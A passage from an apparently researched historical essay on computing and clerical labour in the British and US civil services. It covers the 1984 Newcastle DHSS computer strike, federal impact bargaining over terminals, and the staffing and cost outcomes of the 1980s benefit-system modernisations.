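These figures weaken the managers' argument, though they do not prove that women from the machine grades would have stayed. Industry would presumably have tried to hire them too, and American agencies were also losing programmers to private firms. But the civil service certainly gave up a group of people who already knew the work, and it had found that familiarity with a department's machines predicted success in programming better than aptitude tests did.

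### Did this sink the British computer industry?

Hicks also connects staffing to the decline of Britain's computer industry, which had an early lead in business computing but was failing by the late 1970s. In this account, the government wanted a small group of management-level men to control its computing, so it centralised the work on large mainframes. It also pushed the main British manufacturers to merge into one company, International Computers Limited (ICL), which concentrated on these machines while the market moved towards smaller ones. Fujitsu of Japan eventually bought ICL.

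*Programmed Inequality* concludes that the state's actions "destroyed the British computer industry", a passage that Finn's review quotes with approval. The 2009 thesis was more cautious, describing labour problems as a critical and overlooked cause alongside American competition, the failure to build a world market for British machines and misjudgements about what the public sector needed.

Reviewers have mostly admired the research in *Programmed Inequality*, which won the Wadsworth Prize for Business History. Gilbey, a computer scientist with long experience of public sector computing, accepted that the treatment of women did serious harm, but also blamed a lack of imagination and the petty traditions of the Establishment. The LEO Computers Society, named after the computers that the Lyons teashop company built from 1951, praised the book as well researched but called the hypothesis in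 its title "at best dubious", without giving reasons.

There are reasons to doubt the strongest version of this argument. By the thesis's own account, American firms, above all IBM, were already making much of the best British work irrelevant by 1964 through better organisation and manufacturing, before the government had merged Britain's manufacturers or set up the new grade. The United States also treated keypunching as women's work and ran short of programmers, yet its computer industry led the world. British staffing policy probably explains a good deal about why government projects ran short of skilled people, but it explains much less about why IBM outsold British firms.

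### How the good jobs moved

Computing did not reduce the number of data processing jobs in either government in these years. By 1972 more than 12,000 people worked in data processing for British central government, half of them preparing and keying data. But the original staff can lose out even when the total number of jobs rises. Suppose an office abolishes 100 clerical posts at grade 4 and creates 60 keypunch posts at grade 4 and 40 programming posts at grade 9. The total stays the same and the average grade rises from 4 to 6. If 60 clerks take the keypunch jobs, 40 leave through attrition and all the programmers come from elsewhere, none of the original staff has gone up a grade.

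Hicks found that British officials avoided a clash with the clerical unions by concentrating job cuts in the machine grades, where so many women left anyway that the cuts were hardly noticeable.

The better jobs could also be in another city. In 1961 a third of federal computer staff in the Washington area were in grade 12 or above, compared with a fifth elsewhere. When the British bureau moved from central London to Norwich in the late 1960s, many of its staff found other work in London instead of moving. The bureau replaced them with local recruits and kept growing, so the departures would not have been visible in its total staff numbers.

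Keypunching gave many women work, but the conditions were bad. In 1969, government researchers measured noise of 84 decibels in punch rooms, compared with 45 to 50 in an ordinary office. One study found that quieter rooms and simple amenities such as carpet cut staff turnover by up to 47 per cent. The work also did not last, because terminals later removed much of the need to retype forms.

Other computer jobs had better prospects. Computer specialists and computer operators were among the fastest-growing occupations in the US economy between 1972 and 1980, according to Leon (1982), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each group grew by at least 75 per cent and added more than 200,000 workers. The number of Americans working full time as data entry keyers, in government and elsewhere, eventually fell, from 514,000 in 2000 to 381,000 in 2007, according to *Employed full time*,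 a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED database. Women held about four-fifths of those jobs in 2000 and accounted for 99,000 of the 125,000 lost by 2006, according to FRED's figures for women.

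## Bargaining over new technology and the 1984 Newcastle strike

By the early 1980s terminals were replacing keypunch rooms, and clerks who had never worked with a computer now spent much of the day at a screen. In the US, federal unions could compel bargaining only over how the change affected staff, so they fought legal cases about chairs, rest breaks and lighting. British civil service unions wanted agreements covering the whole change, and their members, unlike American federal staff, could strike. In 1984 a few hundred computer staff at the British social security centre in Newcastle went on strike over a change to their shifts. The government put the cost at £145 million.

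### Chairs, breaks and calculators

The limits on federal bargaining date from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. FLRA's *§ 7106. Management rights* reserves decisions about budgets, layoffs, work assignments and contracting out to managers, so unions facing new terminals had to rely on impact bargaining.

Typically, an agency announced a change and its union replied with a list of proposals. If the agency thought a proposal infringed its rights, it could refuse to discuss the proposal, and the union could appeal to the FLRA. The FLRA decided only whether the agency had to negotiate.

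One such appeal concerned the terminals that the Social Security Administration was introducing in its field offices to modernise claims handling. The American Federation of Government Employees had made 13 proposals about them, and in December 1986 the FLRA's *Decision and Order on Negotiability Issues* went in the union's favour on all 13.

The first proposal was for a 15-minute break from the terminal after every hour of work on it, on top of the normal breaks. The agency objected that this interfered with its right to assign work. The FLRA disagreed, reasoning that staff remain on duty during a rest period, so the agency could give them filing or even more terminal work if the workload required it. The union won the point, but the breaks lost much of their value because a busy office could make its staff work through them.

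The next 11 proposals dealt with the equipment around the terminal. The union wanted adjustable chairs with a choice of arm rests, dimmer switches, shields against glare and radiation, and printers no louder than 60 decibels. The agency argued that this amounted to choosing its technology. The FLRA replied that the agency had to show both that the equipment was part of its technical method of working and that the proposals would interfere with the purpose for which it had adopted the terminals. The agency had shown neither, so the union could insist on negotiating. In 1983, however, the FLRA had ruled that the same agency did not have to negotiate over calculators with memory and percentage functions, because staff did the agency's work on them.

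None of the 13 proposals protected anyone's post or grade. The last was for an office no colder than 65 degrees Fahrenheit. The agency had to negotiate over the breaks but did not have to grant them, and the FLRA stated that it was making no judgement on the proposals' merits.

Staff had good reason to want them. The Butler Cox Foundation (1984), a British consultancy group, reported IBM research in which users struggled to keep up when computers responded more quickly. Their concentration suffered, and they made mistakes and sometimes became upset. The Foundation expected loss of control over the pace of work to become a bigger problem as offices came to depend on automation.

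Impact bargaining could also leave a union very little time. On 18 July 1985 the Internal Revenue Service told its union in Denver that it was sending 18 revenue officers and two tax specialists to the call site of its new automated collection system, 12 to 16 miles from the city centre, for about two months from 4 August. The union submitted ten proposals within eight days, but the agency refused to bargain, arguing that its normal practice had not changed. According to FLRA's *IRS, Washington, DC and IRS, Denver District, Denver, CO and NTEU* (1987), the judge who first heard the case found that the move did change the staff's conditions of employment, but by then the staff had long since returned.

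Some unions tried to get involved before the details were settled. In another case, an agency was replacing separate data systems with a single system that ran on five mainframes and that staff used through remote terminals. The FLRA ruled that the union could bargain for a joint committee on how the agency used the system. The committee could only make recommendations, but the director of the office would have to respond to them.

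### What British unions wanted

British unions aimed for more than this. In 1979 the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, drew up a checklist for negotiating new technology agreements. Its starting principle was that employers should not bring in new equipment until they had agreed terms with the unions. It also called for job security and limits on using computers to measure individual performance. Norway already had a model in the general agreement on computer systems that its main union and employer federations signed in 1975. Norwegian employers had to tell union representatives about a planned system early enough for their views to count, and staff could elect their own representative, known as a data steward, to deal with it.

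These agreements depended on influence early in a project, which was hard to get even where managers were willing. The Butler Cox Foundation listed the reasons. Designers tended to regard users' ideas as naive or out of date, and often cared more about building something technically interesting. Staff sat on steering committees but had little part in the design. They were mostly sceptical of taking part because, in their experience, it had made little difference.

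The consultants drew on the work of the researcher K. D. Eason to explain why timing mattered so much. At the start of a project nearly every option is open, but the staff know almost nothing about the system. They learn more once they start using it, but by then most of the options have gone. A clerk may discover only on the first morning that one claim now takes six screens, after the programmers have moved on. Eason proposed giving staff small, cheap pilot systems to experiment with, so that they could see the consequences for skills, grades and the number of jobs while the design could still change. The consultants warned that involving staff appeared to take much more time and money than the conventional approach.

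Unions at the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS), which ran Britain's benefits, were trying to assess its computer systems for themselves. The Civil and Public Services Association's *A trade union evaluation* (1984), produced with another union, assessed the department's project to put microcomputers in local offices, then in its extended implementation stage. A much larger programme to computerise benefits followed.

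Relations at the department's central office in Newcastle were already poor. In September 1979, four months after Margaret Thatcher became prime minister, the unions there banned overtime. The Chancellor of the Exchequer wrote that "we cannot go on being held to ransom in this way", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Civil Service* (2014), a list of the government's papers on civil service disputes. In the early 1980s the Newcastle unions opposed new technology at the office. Norman Fowler, the minister in charge of the DHSS, then reported in *Introduction of new technology at Newcastle central office* that they had "abandoned their opposition and agreed to co-operate", and Thatcher sent her congratulations.

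### The shift plan

The Newcastle central office had about 10,500 staff and ran the computers that paid state pensions. A linked centre at Washington, a new town nearby, paid child benefit. The computers ran late into the evening and in some areas overnight, so their operators worked shifts and earned shift allowances.

The dispute began with a routine internal audit, which questioned shift arrangements dating from the early 1970s. A management review then concluded that they no longer suited the work. Tony Newton, a social security minister, explained the resulting plan in a Commons debate in October 1984 (Hansard, 1984). Some areas would gain a rotating night shift to cope with the growing number of pensioners and get more use out of very expensive machines. Others would lose a night shift that newer equipment had made unnecessary. The department would also change some hours so that evening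 staff no longer drew a full night allowance for working until shortly after 12.30 am.

The department expected to save £700,000 a year from fewer staff, less overtime and lower allowances. Operators had been among those who gained from earlier computerisation, and now the department was looking for savings from them too.

For some of them, the plan meant a pay cut. Nicholas Brown, the local MP, described a junior data processor whose weekly pay would fall from £120 to £110.50. Another MP, also in Hansard, gave a similar figure for the cut, £42 a month. Archy Kirkwood, the Liberal MP who called the October debate, reported another objection from the strikers. Under the old rota, they could work out their shifts weeks ahead, but they understood that the new one would make this impossible.

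Kirkwood also complained that the unions had played no part in the review, and called this "the industrial relations of the Stone Age". Newton replied that the department had followed its procedures. It had told the unions that the review was about to start, and had given them the report before it told individual staff. The unions could therefore respond only to a finished plan. They proposed their own savings of £610,000 a year, which would have left allowances unchanged. On these figures the two sides were £90,000 a year apart, though Kirkwood had not seen the government's answer to the unions' calculations.

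The staff banned overtime and began a work to rule in November 1983, doing only what their rules strictly required. Christmas bonuses were going out to 300,000 pensioners at the time, and some payments arrived two or three days late, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. Negotiations started in January 1984 and were still going on when the unions called a strike from 14 May. The strike closed the pensions computer.

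According to Hansard, 408 staff were on strike in July. By late October there were 493, of whom 379 were operations staff in the shift areas and 114 were colleagues whom the plan did not directly affect. The strikers made up less than 5 per cent of central office staff.

### Fourteen million payments without a computer

Most pensioners and parents collected their money at a post office, where a clerk took a dated order from their book for each payment. The Newcastle computers printed these books, and Newcastle could not replace any that ran out during the strike. The department arranged for post offices to keep paying people who presented the stub of the old book.

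| Usual method of payment | People affected | What happened during the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Order book from Newcastle | 7 million pensioners and 7 million child benefit recipients | Post offices paid on the stubs of expired books |
| Order book from a local office | 1.6 million pensioners receiving a means-tested supplement | Local staff issued books by hand as usual |
| Bank credit | 600,000 to 700,000 | Accounts received credits, but staff could not enter changes in pensioners' circumstances |
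| Payable order sent by post, in Britain | About 430,000 | Officials paid by hand the four-fifths or so who got in touch |
| Payable order sent by post, overseas | About 300,000 | Officials paid a similar share by hand |

The stubs worked because most people were due the same amount every week and already held proof of it. Fewer people were paid by post or through a bank, but they were harder to help because the department could not reliably identify them without the computer. Some pensions were still going into the bank accounts of people who had died.

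The annual increase in benefits took effect in late November. The department printed covers showing the new rates, and post offices attached them to the stubs. The department expected to pay the increase and the £10 Christmas bonus on time in the vast majority of cases, though Newton would not guarantee every one.

The service was still much worse than before. Pensioners who used to save up three or four weeks' orders and cash them together could now collect only one payment a week. About 3,500 new pensioners in Scotland had to claim through local offices. The charity Age Concern had told Kirkwood that some pensioners had received nothing for many weeks, but he had not been able to confirm any cases. The department had paid nearly 30,000 refunds of overpaid national insurance by 10 July 1984, compared with about 42,000 by the same point in 1983. The stopped computers also ran the payroll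 for the department's own staff and ministers, so some staff had to assess their own pay.

### How the strike ended

The government offered to protect existing shift workers rather than the allowances themselves. According to Hansard, it promised in July that none of these workers would lose pay before April 1986 at the earliest, when it would review the position. People recruited later would presumably earn the lower rates. The American agencies of the 1950s and 1960s had protected their permanent clerks in a similar way, by letting the losses from the change fall on people they had not yet hired.

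Hansard records that later that month the government agreed to talks under the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (ACAS), a public body that helps to settle disputes. No civil service dispute had gone to ACAS before. The talks lasted about 15 hours and ended without a settlement. According to Fowler, in *Newcastle computer centre strike*, a union was at one stage ready to accept the government's terms if they were presented as a conciliation proposal.

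Ministers discussed tougher measures in private. In late August, the fifteenth week of the strike, they had a plan to recruit new staff if the strikers rejected the latest offer, according to the DHSS minister Rhodes Boyson in *The DHSS Newcastle shiftworking dispute*. The Treasury minister Barney Hayhoe warned in *DHSS Newcastle shiftworking dispute* that casual staff might give militants an opportunity to spread the action. Mayhew, one of the government's law officers, raised the risk in *The Newcastle shift dispute* of a legal challenge if the department changed its employees' terms without their agreement. When an MP called for the operators' dismissal in October, Newton answered in Hansard that this was not appropriate during negotiations.

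The government was also counting on the November increase to weaken the strikers' position. In *The computer strike at DHSS Newcastle*, David Willetts advised the prime minister's office that the strikers would realise they were "in for a long struggle" once they found they could not stop the increase. By then Fowler had no more to offer, and he told Thatcher in *Newcastle shift dispute* that the government had reached its "bottom line".

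The strikers split in the same week as the increase. On 27 November Newton announced that the striking members of two unions had overwhelmingly accepted the offer and would return the next day, according to Hansard. A later answer in Hansard identifies the two as the Society of Civil and Public Servants and the Civil Service Union. Strikers in the third union, the Civil and Public Services Association, voted to stay out, against the advice of their national officials. The union's leaders then spent part of the winter trying to persuade them to go back.

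Those members stayed on strike for another eight weeks and returned to work in the week of 21 January 1985, after more than eight months. Fowler presented the result to Thatcher as a victory. In *Newcastle shiftworkers dispute* he conceded that the dispute had been costly but argued it had shown the government's "determination to make change where change is necessary". This suggests that the department got its new shifts in return for protecting the pay of existing staff.

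The service took much longer to recover. According to Hansard (1985), post offices would keep paying about 7 million pensioners and widows on stubs until the department had replaced all their books, which it expected to take until June. By late July the emergency payments had ended, but the office still had such a backlog that some letters waited up to four weeks for attention, according to Hansard.

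### What it cost and why so few people could do it

In October 1984 an opposition spokesman suggested that the dispute was costing £100 million a year. Newton thought this was about three times too high, though he had not yet agreed a fee with the Post Office. The final estimate for 1984–85, given in a parliamentary answer in June 1985 (Hansard), was £145 million. This comprised £110 million for the Post Office, £34 million for extra staff and overtime, and £5 million for publicity and postage, less about £4 million that the department saved on the strikers' salaries and on sending out order books.

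Press reports had put the Post Office's fee at 38p or 50p for each payment. At 38p, one week's payments to 7 million pensioners would cost about £2.7 million, nearly four times what the new shifts were expected to save in a year. The whole bill equalled about 207 years of that saving.

The operators could impose this cost because nearly every payment depended on their work. Before computers, a strike by a few hundred pensions clerks would have delayed only the claims those clerks handled. By 1984 the central records were on magnetic tape, and only the operators ran the machines that read them. The other 10,000 people in the office lacked the skills to take over, and no second installation was ready to run the work. The centralisation that Hicks described was meant partly to keep computing under a few managers, but it left the service dependent on a small group of operators whom those managers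 did not control.

A strike on this scale was also cheap for the unions because fewer than 500 people lost their wages, compared with 10,500 if everyone at Newcastle had walked out.

The department filled 3,000 additional posts to deal with the consequences of the strike, according to Hansard, or about six for every striker. This gives only a rough idea of how much work the computers had been doing, since some of those staff were clearing up errors and arrears that the strike had caused. But even with the extra staff and the use of 20,600 post offices, the department could not do everything the computers had done.

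The strikers could cause expense much more easily than they could win. They had stopped the machines, but most of the money still reached people. The government could afford the bill, and ministers seem to have thought that giving in would cost more in later disputes. A benefit that changed every week would have been far harder to pay on a stub, and the outcome might have been different.

Willcocks and Mason (1987), in *Computerising*, blamed the strike on poor planning. They argued that the department had set itself limited objectives and had failed to understand how its plans would affect staff and industrial relations. Such failures, they warned, show up when an organisation tries to carry out its plans. To avoid them, they recommended giving personnel specialists from both the employer and the unions an influential role from the planning stage.

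Much of the record supports them. The review was meant to save £700,000, but as far as ministers' accounts show, nobody weighed what a stoppage could cost, and the unions had no part in the review until it was complete. Management could have considered the unions' alternative savings more easily before it had committed itself to a plan. But better planning might not have been enough. The two sides negotiated for four months before the strike, and hundreds of staff later rejected an offer that protected their pay and that their own officials recommended. Ministers had also wanted since 1979 to stop giving way to the Newcastle unions. Earlier consultation would probably have produced a cheaper rota, but it is less certain that the government would have accepted one that kept the allowances unchanged.

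### Putting the computers out of reach

The strike made the government look for ways to depend less on its computer staff. In 1987 a civil service pay dispute again disrupted several computer operations, including the main value added tax installation at Southend. Lord Young, the trade and industry secretary, asked for a report, which the Treasury completed in June 1988. Mueller sent it to the Chancellor with a confidential list of the most important systems and what could be done if staff stopped work (Mueller 1988, *Government Computer Systems*).

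Departments had made some progress on emergency payments. When the 1987 dispute threatened unemployment benefit, managers went back to paying claimants with handwritten girocheques, and the Treasury judged that this had worked. Public service pensions were too large an operation for the responsible department to run by hand, so the plan was to re-run old bank tapes and pay on expired books, much as in 1984.

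The Treasury's longer-term answer was to spread the work out. The DHSS was setting up area computer centres that could take on each other's work, and was testing a system at Lytham, in Lancashire, that could be converted to pay pensions if work at Newcastle stopped. The Employment Act 1988 also emphasised how union members voted at each location, which would make it harder for a union to call a strike across a network of small centres than at one large one.

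Contracting out went further because it removed the staff from the civil service altogether. Under a facilities management contract, a private company runs a department's computers. Customs had chosen this arrangement for its new freight system, and the Treasury noted that this had removed much of the risk of a strike there. The DHSS was considering privatising the unemployment benefit computing at Reading and Livingston, where 600 staff worked on old computers. Companies had tendered to do the work with far fewer people, and the Treasury observed in its paper that the work could be put "beyond reach" of the civil service unions.

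The paper accepted that contracting out might not save money, but that a department could be justified in paying a contractor more than its own staff would cost if this was needed to reduce the risk of strikes to an acceptable level. Some of the savings that agencies later claimed from contracting out may therefore have mattered less to them than control, at least where a strike could stop a payment system. The Treasury also recognised that bringing in contractors could itself provoke a strike.

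It also recommended that departments avoid, as far as practicable, posting people with a known history of industrial action to key computer work, and that they move existing staff who had shown a "disposition" to disrupt it. The paper acknowledged that a shortage of computer staff made this difficult, so the government still needed the skills of the operators it was trying to depend on less.

The Treasury considered offering the unions something in return for a promise not to strike. It rejected the idea, partly because it doubted that the unions could hold their members to such a deal, as the vote at Newcastle had shown. It also thought that staff who gave up the right to strike would expect binding arbitration on their pay, and that the cost of this would almost certainly be unacceptable.

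## Promised savings and actual service in the benefit systems of the 1980s

In 1982, two years before the Newcastle strike, the British and American social security authorities each announced a plan to rebuild their computer systems. Both meant to put terminals on the desks of staff who dealt with claimants, and both came to expect to cut thousands of clerical posts. Each plan soon cost far more than first forecast. American auditors closely tracked staffing and service, while British ministers mostly published forecasts.

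| | Britain: Operational Strategy | United States: modernisation plan and staff cut |
|---|---|---|
| First cost forecast | £700 million over 20 years (1982) | $500 million over 5 years (1982) |
| Later cost forecast | £1,755 million to 1999, at 1988–89 prices (1991) | Nearly $1 billion (1986) |
| Posts due to go | 25,000 (1982), 16,000 (1987), 21,000 (1989) | 17,006 (1985) |
| Posts that went | No count in ministers' answers | About 17,000, on time |
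| Errors | Ministers reported better accuracy, without figures | Retirement claims free of payment error fell from 97.1% to 96.3%, 1985 to 1987 |
| Waiting | Ministers reported faster claims, without figures | Retirement claims faster, disability claims and appeals slower |

### Britain's Operational Strategy

The Department of Health and Social Security planned to link every local benefit office to a network of mainframes. John Major, then a junior minister there and later prime minister, set out the stages in *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on Computerisation* (1986). The microcomputers that the unions had been assessing were a stopgap for the most laborious means-tested calculations. With the unions' agreement, the department had already installed them in most of the 450 offices due to get them. The permanent system would start as a prototype at Lytham in 1988. If it worked, the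 department would build three area computer centres and begin connecting offices across the country in 1989.

In 1982 the department put the cost at about £700 million over 20 years and the net savings at £1,200 million. A minister called these "very broad estimates" because the work would not finish until the mid-1990s (Hansard, 1984). The number of posts to be saved was just as uncertain. The department's earliest figure was about 25,000 (Hansard, 1990), nearly a quarter of the 106,000 people who administered benefits in 1983–84. By November 1987 the forecast was around 16,000 (Hansard, 1987). The department raised it to 21,000 after analysing workloads and what the system would do in more detail.

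In July 1991, as the department was finishing the installation, the junior minister Ann Widdecombe gave the cost and savings for each year (Hansard, 1991). Her figures, at 1988–89 prices, add up as follows.

| Financial years | Cost (£ million) | Savings (£ million) | Balance (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 to 1990–91 | 838.7 | 300.3 | −538.4 |
| 1991–92 | 224.4 | 189.0 | −35.4 |
| 1992–93 to 1998–99 | 692.0 | 1,798.1 | +1,106.1 |
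| Total | 1,755.1 | 2,287.4 | +532.3 |

On these figures the programme would break even in 1995–96, ten years after spending began. Because the £532 million gain comes late, it is worth only about £190 million in 1985–86 at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. It also relies heavily on cutting posts, since staff savings make up 85 per cent of total savings. If just over a quarter of those staff savings had failed to appear, there would have been no gain.

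The staff savings were due to reach £229 million a year, or about £10,900 for each of the 21,000 posts. At that rate, the £81 million for 1990–91 represents some 7,400 posts, and the £164 million forecast for 1991–92 some 15,000. The department therefore expected the number of posts saved to double in the year it finished installing the terminals, so most of the British posts were to go once the new system was in place. Savings before then were slow to appear. In March 1989 a minister reported only "some small savings" (Hansard, 1989), and on Widdecombe's figures the programme cost more than twice what it saved that year.

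A later answer in Hansard put the total cost to 1998–99 at £2.64 billion, of which the department had spent £1.55 billion by the end of 1992–93. The answer gave no price basis, so some of the increase may be inflation. Kelsey (1994), in *2.6bn pounds DSS computer 'failure'*, reported a study co-written by Leslie Willcocks, who had also examined the Newcastle strike. The study concluded that the cost had risen almost fourfold from the original £700 million and that the department was unlikely to achieve any of the savings it had forecast in 1989. It blamed managers for ending staff participation and bringing in consultants, who cost up to £22 million a year.

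The department replied that inflation and fundamental changes to the benefits had pushed up the cost. It also claimed savings of more than £3 billion, which its spokeswoman could not itemise. That figure is hard to credit, because only three years earlier Widdecombe had forecast savings of about £970 million by March 1994. But the fourfold increase in cost is also an unfair measure, since it presumably compares 1982 pounds with 1990s pounds, and the department had to write its software for new rules. In 1988 income support replaced supplementary benefit, the main means-tested payment. The change makes it hard to say how much clerical work the computers removed and how much disappeared with the old rules.

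There is even less evidence about the effect on claimants. The social security minister Gillian Shephard told MPs in May 1990 that computers had improved the speed and accuracy of claims, but she gave no error rates or waiting times (Hansard, 1990). She also said that the department had been able to move benefit processing out of London to places where it could recruit and keep good staff more easily. This may well have helped Londoners whose offices were short of clerks, but it also moved the processing jobs out of London.

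The department brought its target for completing the main local office benefits forward by nine months, to mid-1991 (Hansard, 1988). Installation, at least, seems to have kept to this date, as the programme had reached 411 of 451 offices by January 1991 (Hansard, 1991).

### An American cut with its dates fixed in advance

The US Social Security Administration badly needed new computers. Between 1972 and 1981 Congress passed 15 laws changing its main programmes, and the agency had seven commissioners or acting commissioners. Its worst failure came with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a means-tested benefit for people who are old, blind or disabled. Congress gave the agency 14 months to prepare. Each office had one or two terminals on an unreliable network, and claimants queued for hours before staff told them to come back another day. In 1982 the agency announced a Systems Modernization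 Plan to fix its problems. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Social Security Administration and Information Technology* (1986) recounts this history and reviews the plan.

By 1986 the plan's forecast cost had doubled and the agency had spent about a fifth of it. The agency had done well with hardware. The upgrade raised the average time between failures on its main computers from 270 hours to 19,000. Software was behind schedule, and bringing 50 years of records into one database was much further behind. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that the agency either did not understand these problems or was hiding them.

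The Grace Commission, a panel of business executives that President Reagan had asked to find savings, recommended eliminating 17,000 of the agency's posts and closing more than 800 local offices, according to a senator at a 1985 hearing of the Senate Aging Committee. In early 1985 the agency announced that it would cut 17,006 posts, 21 per cent of its staff, by the end of September 1990. It listed where every cut would come from, but the match with the commission's figure suggests that it chose the total first. GAO (1986) checked the list about a year later.

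| Source of the saving | Posts | Position in March 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised claims in local offices | 5,325 | Terminals 14 months late |
| Changes in the 1985 and 1986 budgets | 3,602 | First year's savings 24% below forecast |
| Further changes of a similar kind | 3,279 | No specific change behind the 2,300 posts due after 1987 |
| Review of local offices | 2,000 | Dropped from the plan |
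| Fewer support staff | 1,200 | Agency still asking support staff what they did |
| Local offices approving more claims themselves | 1,000 | Reduced to about 400 |
| Contracting out or improving some operations | 600 | Reviews not due to finish until fiscal year 1988 |
| Total | 17,006 | Unchanged |

About 2,600 of the posts had therefore lost their justification within a year and another 2,300 had never had a specific one, but the agency kept the target.

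The largest item, the Claims Modernization Project, would certainly remove work. In the existing system, a claims representative interviewed the claimant and filled in paper forms, a data review technician checked and coded them, and a transcriber keyed the codes into the central computer. With a terminal on the desk, the claims representative could key the answers during the interview, and the agency would no longer need the other two jobs. The forecast of 5,325 posts came from a study of two pilot offices out of about 1,300. A follow-up in the same two offices confirmed that work on retirement claims would fall substantially. The agency also made a sensible start on redeployment by creating a job that combined the technician's work with serving the public, and by December 1985 it had moved 123 technicians into it.

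The agency cut staff faster than planned, while the terminals expected to reduce the need for them were delayed. It had planned to finish installing the terminals nationwide in September 1987, the last month of the 1987 fiscal year, so it scheduled the project's biggest saving, 2,525 posts, for fiscal year 1988. In January 1986 it moved the installation date back 14 months to November 1988, after the end of that fiscal year. Its 1985 timetable called for a cumulative cut of 10,606 posts by September 1988, but by then it had cut about 13,100, according to GAO's *Views of Agency Personnel on Service Quality and Staff Reductions* (1989).

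Unlike the installation schedule, staff numbers depended on the annual budget. Congress tried to slow the cut by funding 1,000 more posts in fiscal year 1986 than the president had requested. Three months later the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, a deficit-reduction law, reduced the agency's main administrative budget by 4.3 per cent, and the agency eliminated 1,180 posts to comply. It also cut overtime, which it would have needed to cover a late system, from a planned 3,113 work-years to 1,775 (a work-year is one person's full-time work for a year). Dayen (2025), a journalist writing about later cuts at the agency, adds that savings on staff in the 1980s were paying for the computers and a new telephone service. If so, the agency could hardly have kept its staff until the computers were ready.

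Writing the savings into budgets also made it risky to stop and fix the computers. In August 1986 GAO recommended halting purchases for the modernisation plan while Congress reconsidered it. The software was far from ready, so a pause made technical sense. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that delay could damage the service if staff cuts went ahead, because the agency would then lack both the clerks and the terminals it needed. It favoured proceeding cautiously under closer supervision. It also warned that if Congress gave the agency a new task during the cuts, large backlogs could return and discredit the modernisation before it was complete.

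The US Internal Revenue Service replaced the computers in its service centres shortly before the 1985 filing season. The new system ran slowly at first, and the agency could not postpone the work, so many taxpayers waited weeks longer than usual for their refunds.

### Where the first year's savings came from

In fiscal year 1985, the first year of the cut, the Social Security Administration expected changes in its systems and procedures to save 2,219 work-years, but they saved 1,683. GAO's breakdown shows that new computer systems did much worse than new procedures.

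| Type of change | Expected work-years saved | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 1,272 | 1,178 | 7% |
| Computer systems | 611 | 345 | 44% |
| Changes begun the year before | 336 | 160 | 52% |

Even the savings from procedural changes owed a good deal to luck. A change to the yearly reappraisal of people's earnings saved 259 work-years, though the agency had budgeted for none. Without it, savings from procedures would have fallen 28 per cent short of the budgeted amount. The agency expected to save 62 work-years in issuing Social Security numbers but saved only two.

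The agency still ended the year with work-years to spare, because much of the work it had budgeted for never arrived. Congress had just made some benefits taxable, and the agency set aside 1,483 work-years to answer questions about the change but needed only 452. Claims took 1,184 fewer work-years than budgeted. Together, these two differences were about four times the shortfall in savings from the new systems and procedures. The government had also suspended most reviews of whether disabled people still qualified, which reduced the work further. The agency had fewer people mainly because it had less to do, but a manager looking at the year's results could reasonably have thought the plan was succeeding.

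### Did the service hold?

The agency argued that it had cut thousands of posts while its main measures of service stayed steady or improved, and the evidence for this is respectable. GAO's *Staff Reductions and Service Quality* (1988) gives the agency's own indicators, some of which are below. The last two columns cover the year to September 1985 and the last three months of 1987.

| Indicator | 1985 | Late 1987 |
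|---|---|---|
| Days to process a retirement or survivor's claim | 22 | 19.1 |
| Days to process a disability insurance claim | 70 | 72.4 |
| Days to process an SSI claim from a blind or disabled person | 65 | 76.3 |
| Days to complete an appeal hearing | 167 | 211 |
| Appeal hearings waiting | 107,000 | 150,000 |
| Retirement and survivors' claims waiting in local offices | 155,000 | 99,000 |
| Retirement and survivors' claims free of payment error | 97.1% | 96.3% |

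Retirement claims, which are relatively simple, were processed faster, while claims that needed more judgement took longer. GAO's *Staff Reductions and Service Quality* (1987) attributes part of the delay in disability claims to a 1984 law on mental impairment. By February 1988 hearings took 222 days on average, and the agency was hiring more judges to hear cases. GAO stressed that it could not establish whether the staff cuts had caused any of these changes.

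One of them does trace back to the cuts. To save posts, the agency let local offices approve nearly all retirement claims instead of sending the harder ones to specialist service centres. An agency study found that claims handled this way had a 2.1 per cent higher error rate than the service centres had achieved. The agency had predicted a temporary drop in accuracy, and accuracy recovered to 96.8 per cent in the next quarter.

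The agency was also checking less of its own work. Up to 1983 it had examined 214,000 new retirement claims for errors, and for 1986 to 1988 it examined 56,000. It was testing a new system that would examine 8,200. GAO judged that the national error rate was still reliable. But with the smaller sample, the agency could no longer measure the accuracy of individual offices, and the cuts varied widely between them.

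Staff gave GAO a much less favourable account. In 1985 auditors interviewed five officials of the American Federation of Government Employees and 17 local office staff in the Philadelphia region. They reported longer waits, more errors, less patience with the public and fewer talks to pensioners' groups, and said staff neglected work that managers did not track. None of them could produce specific evidence, but the agency did not then systematically record waiting times in its offices and had little data on how often its 45 million callers a year got a busy signal.

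When the agency started measuring office waits, it recorded a fall in the average from 7.2 minutes in late 1986 to 5.4 minutes a year later. But by then it was encouraging people to make appointments and to claim by telephone. The share of claims it took by telephone roughly doubled in a year, to nearly 40 per cent by April 1988, so fewer people waited in offices. Most staff thought telephone claims were good for the public, but these claims also moved part of the queue onto the telephone, where the agency measured delay poorly.

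In the summer of 1988 GAO surveyed several hundred managers and staff in local offices and compared their answers with those from a 1986 survey. The share of local managers who thought their office's performance was declining had risen from 11 to 47 per cent, and 91 per cent of those who saw a decline blamed reduced staffing. One respondent wrote that the office was meeting its targets but that "our service to the public has diminished dramatically". Another described leaving work undone if it did not count towards the agency's goals. The lowest ratings went to telephone access, public information and changes to benefits people were already receiving.

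Seventy-two per cent of staff and 82 per cent of managers were satisfied with the level of automation, but only 16 per cent of staff and 19 per cent of managers were satisfied with the number of staff. Where service had held up, managers credited automation, among other things.

Opinions like these do not prove that service got worse. The chief judges of the hearing offices were far more positive, and 51 per cent thought their office was improving, although hearings were taking longer. Nearly two-thirds of them had kept or gained staff, which may have coloured their view, just as losing colleagues may have coloured the view in local offices. Among members of the public who had dealt with the agency, 87 per cent rated its service good or very good in January 1988, up from 78 per cent in 1984.

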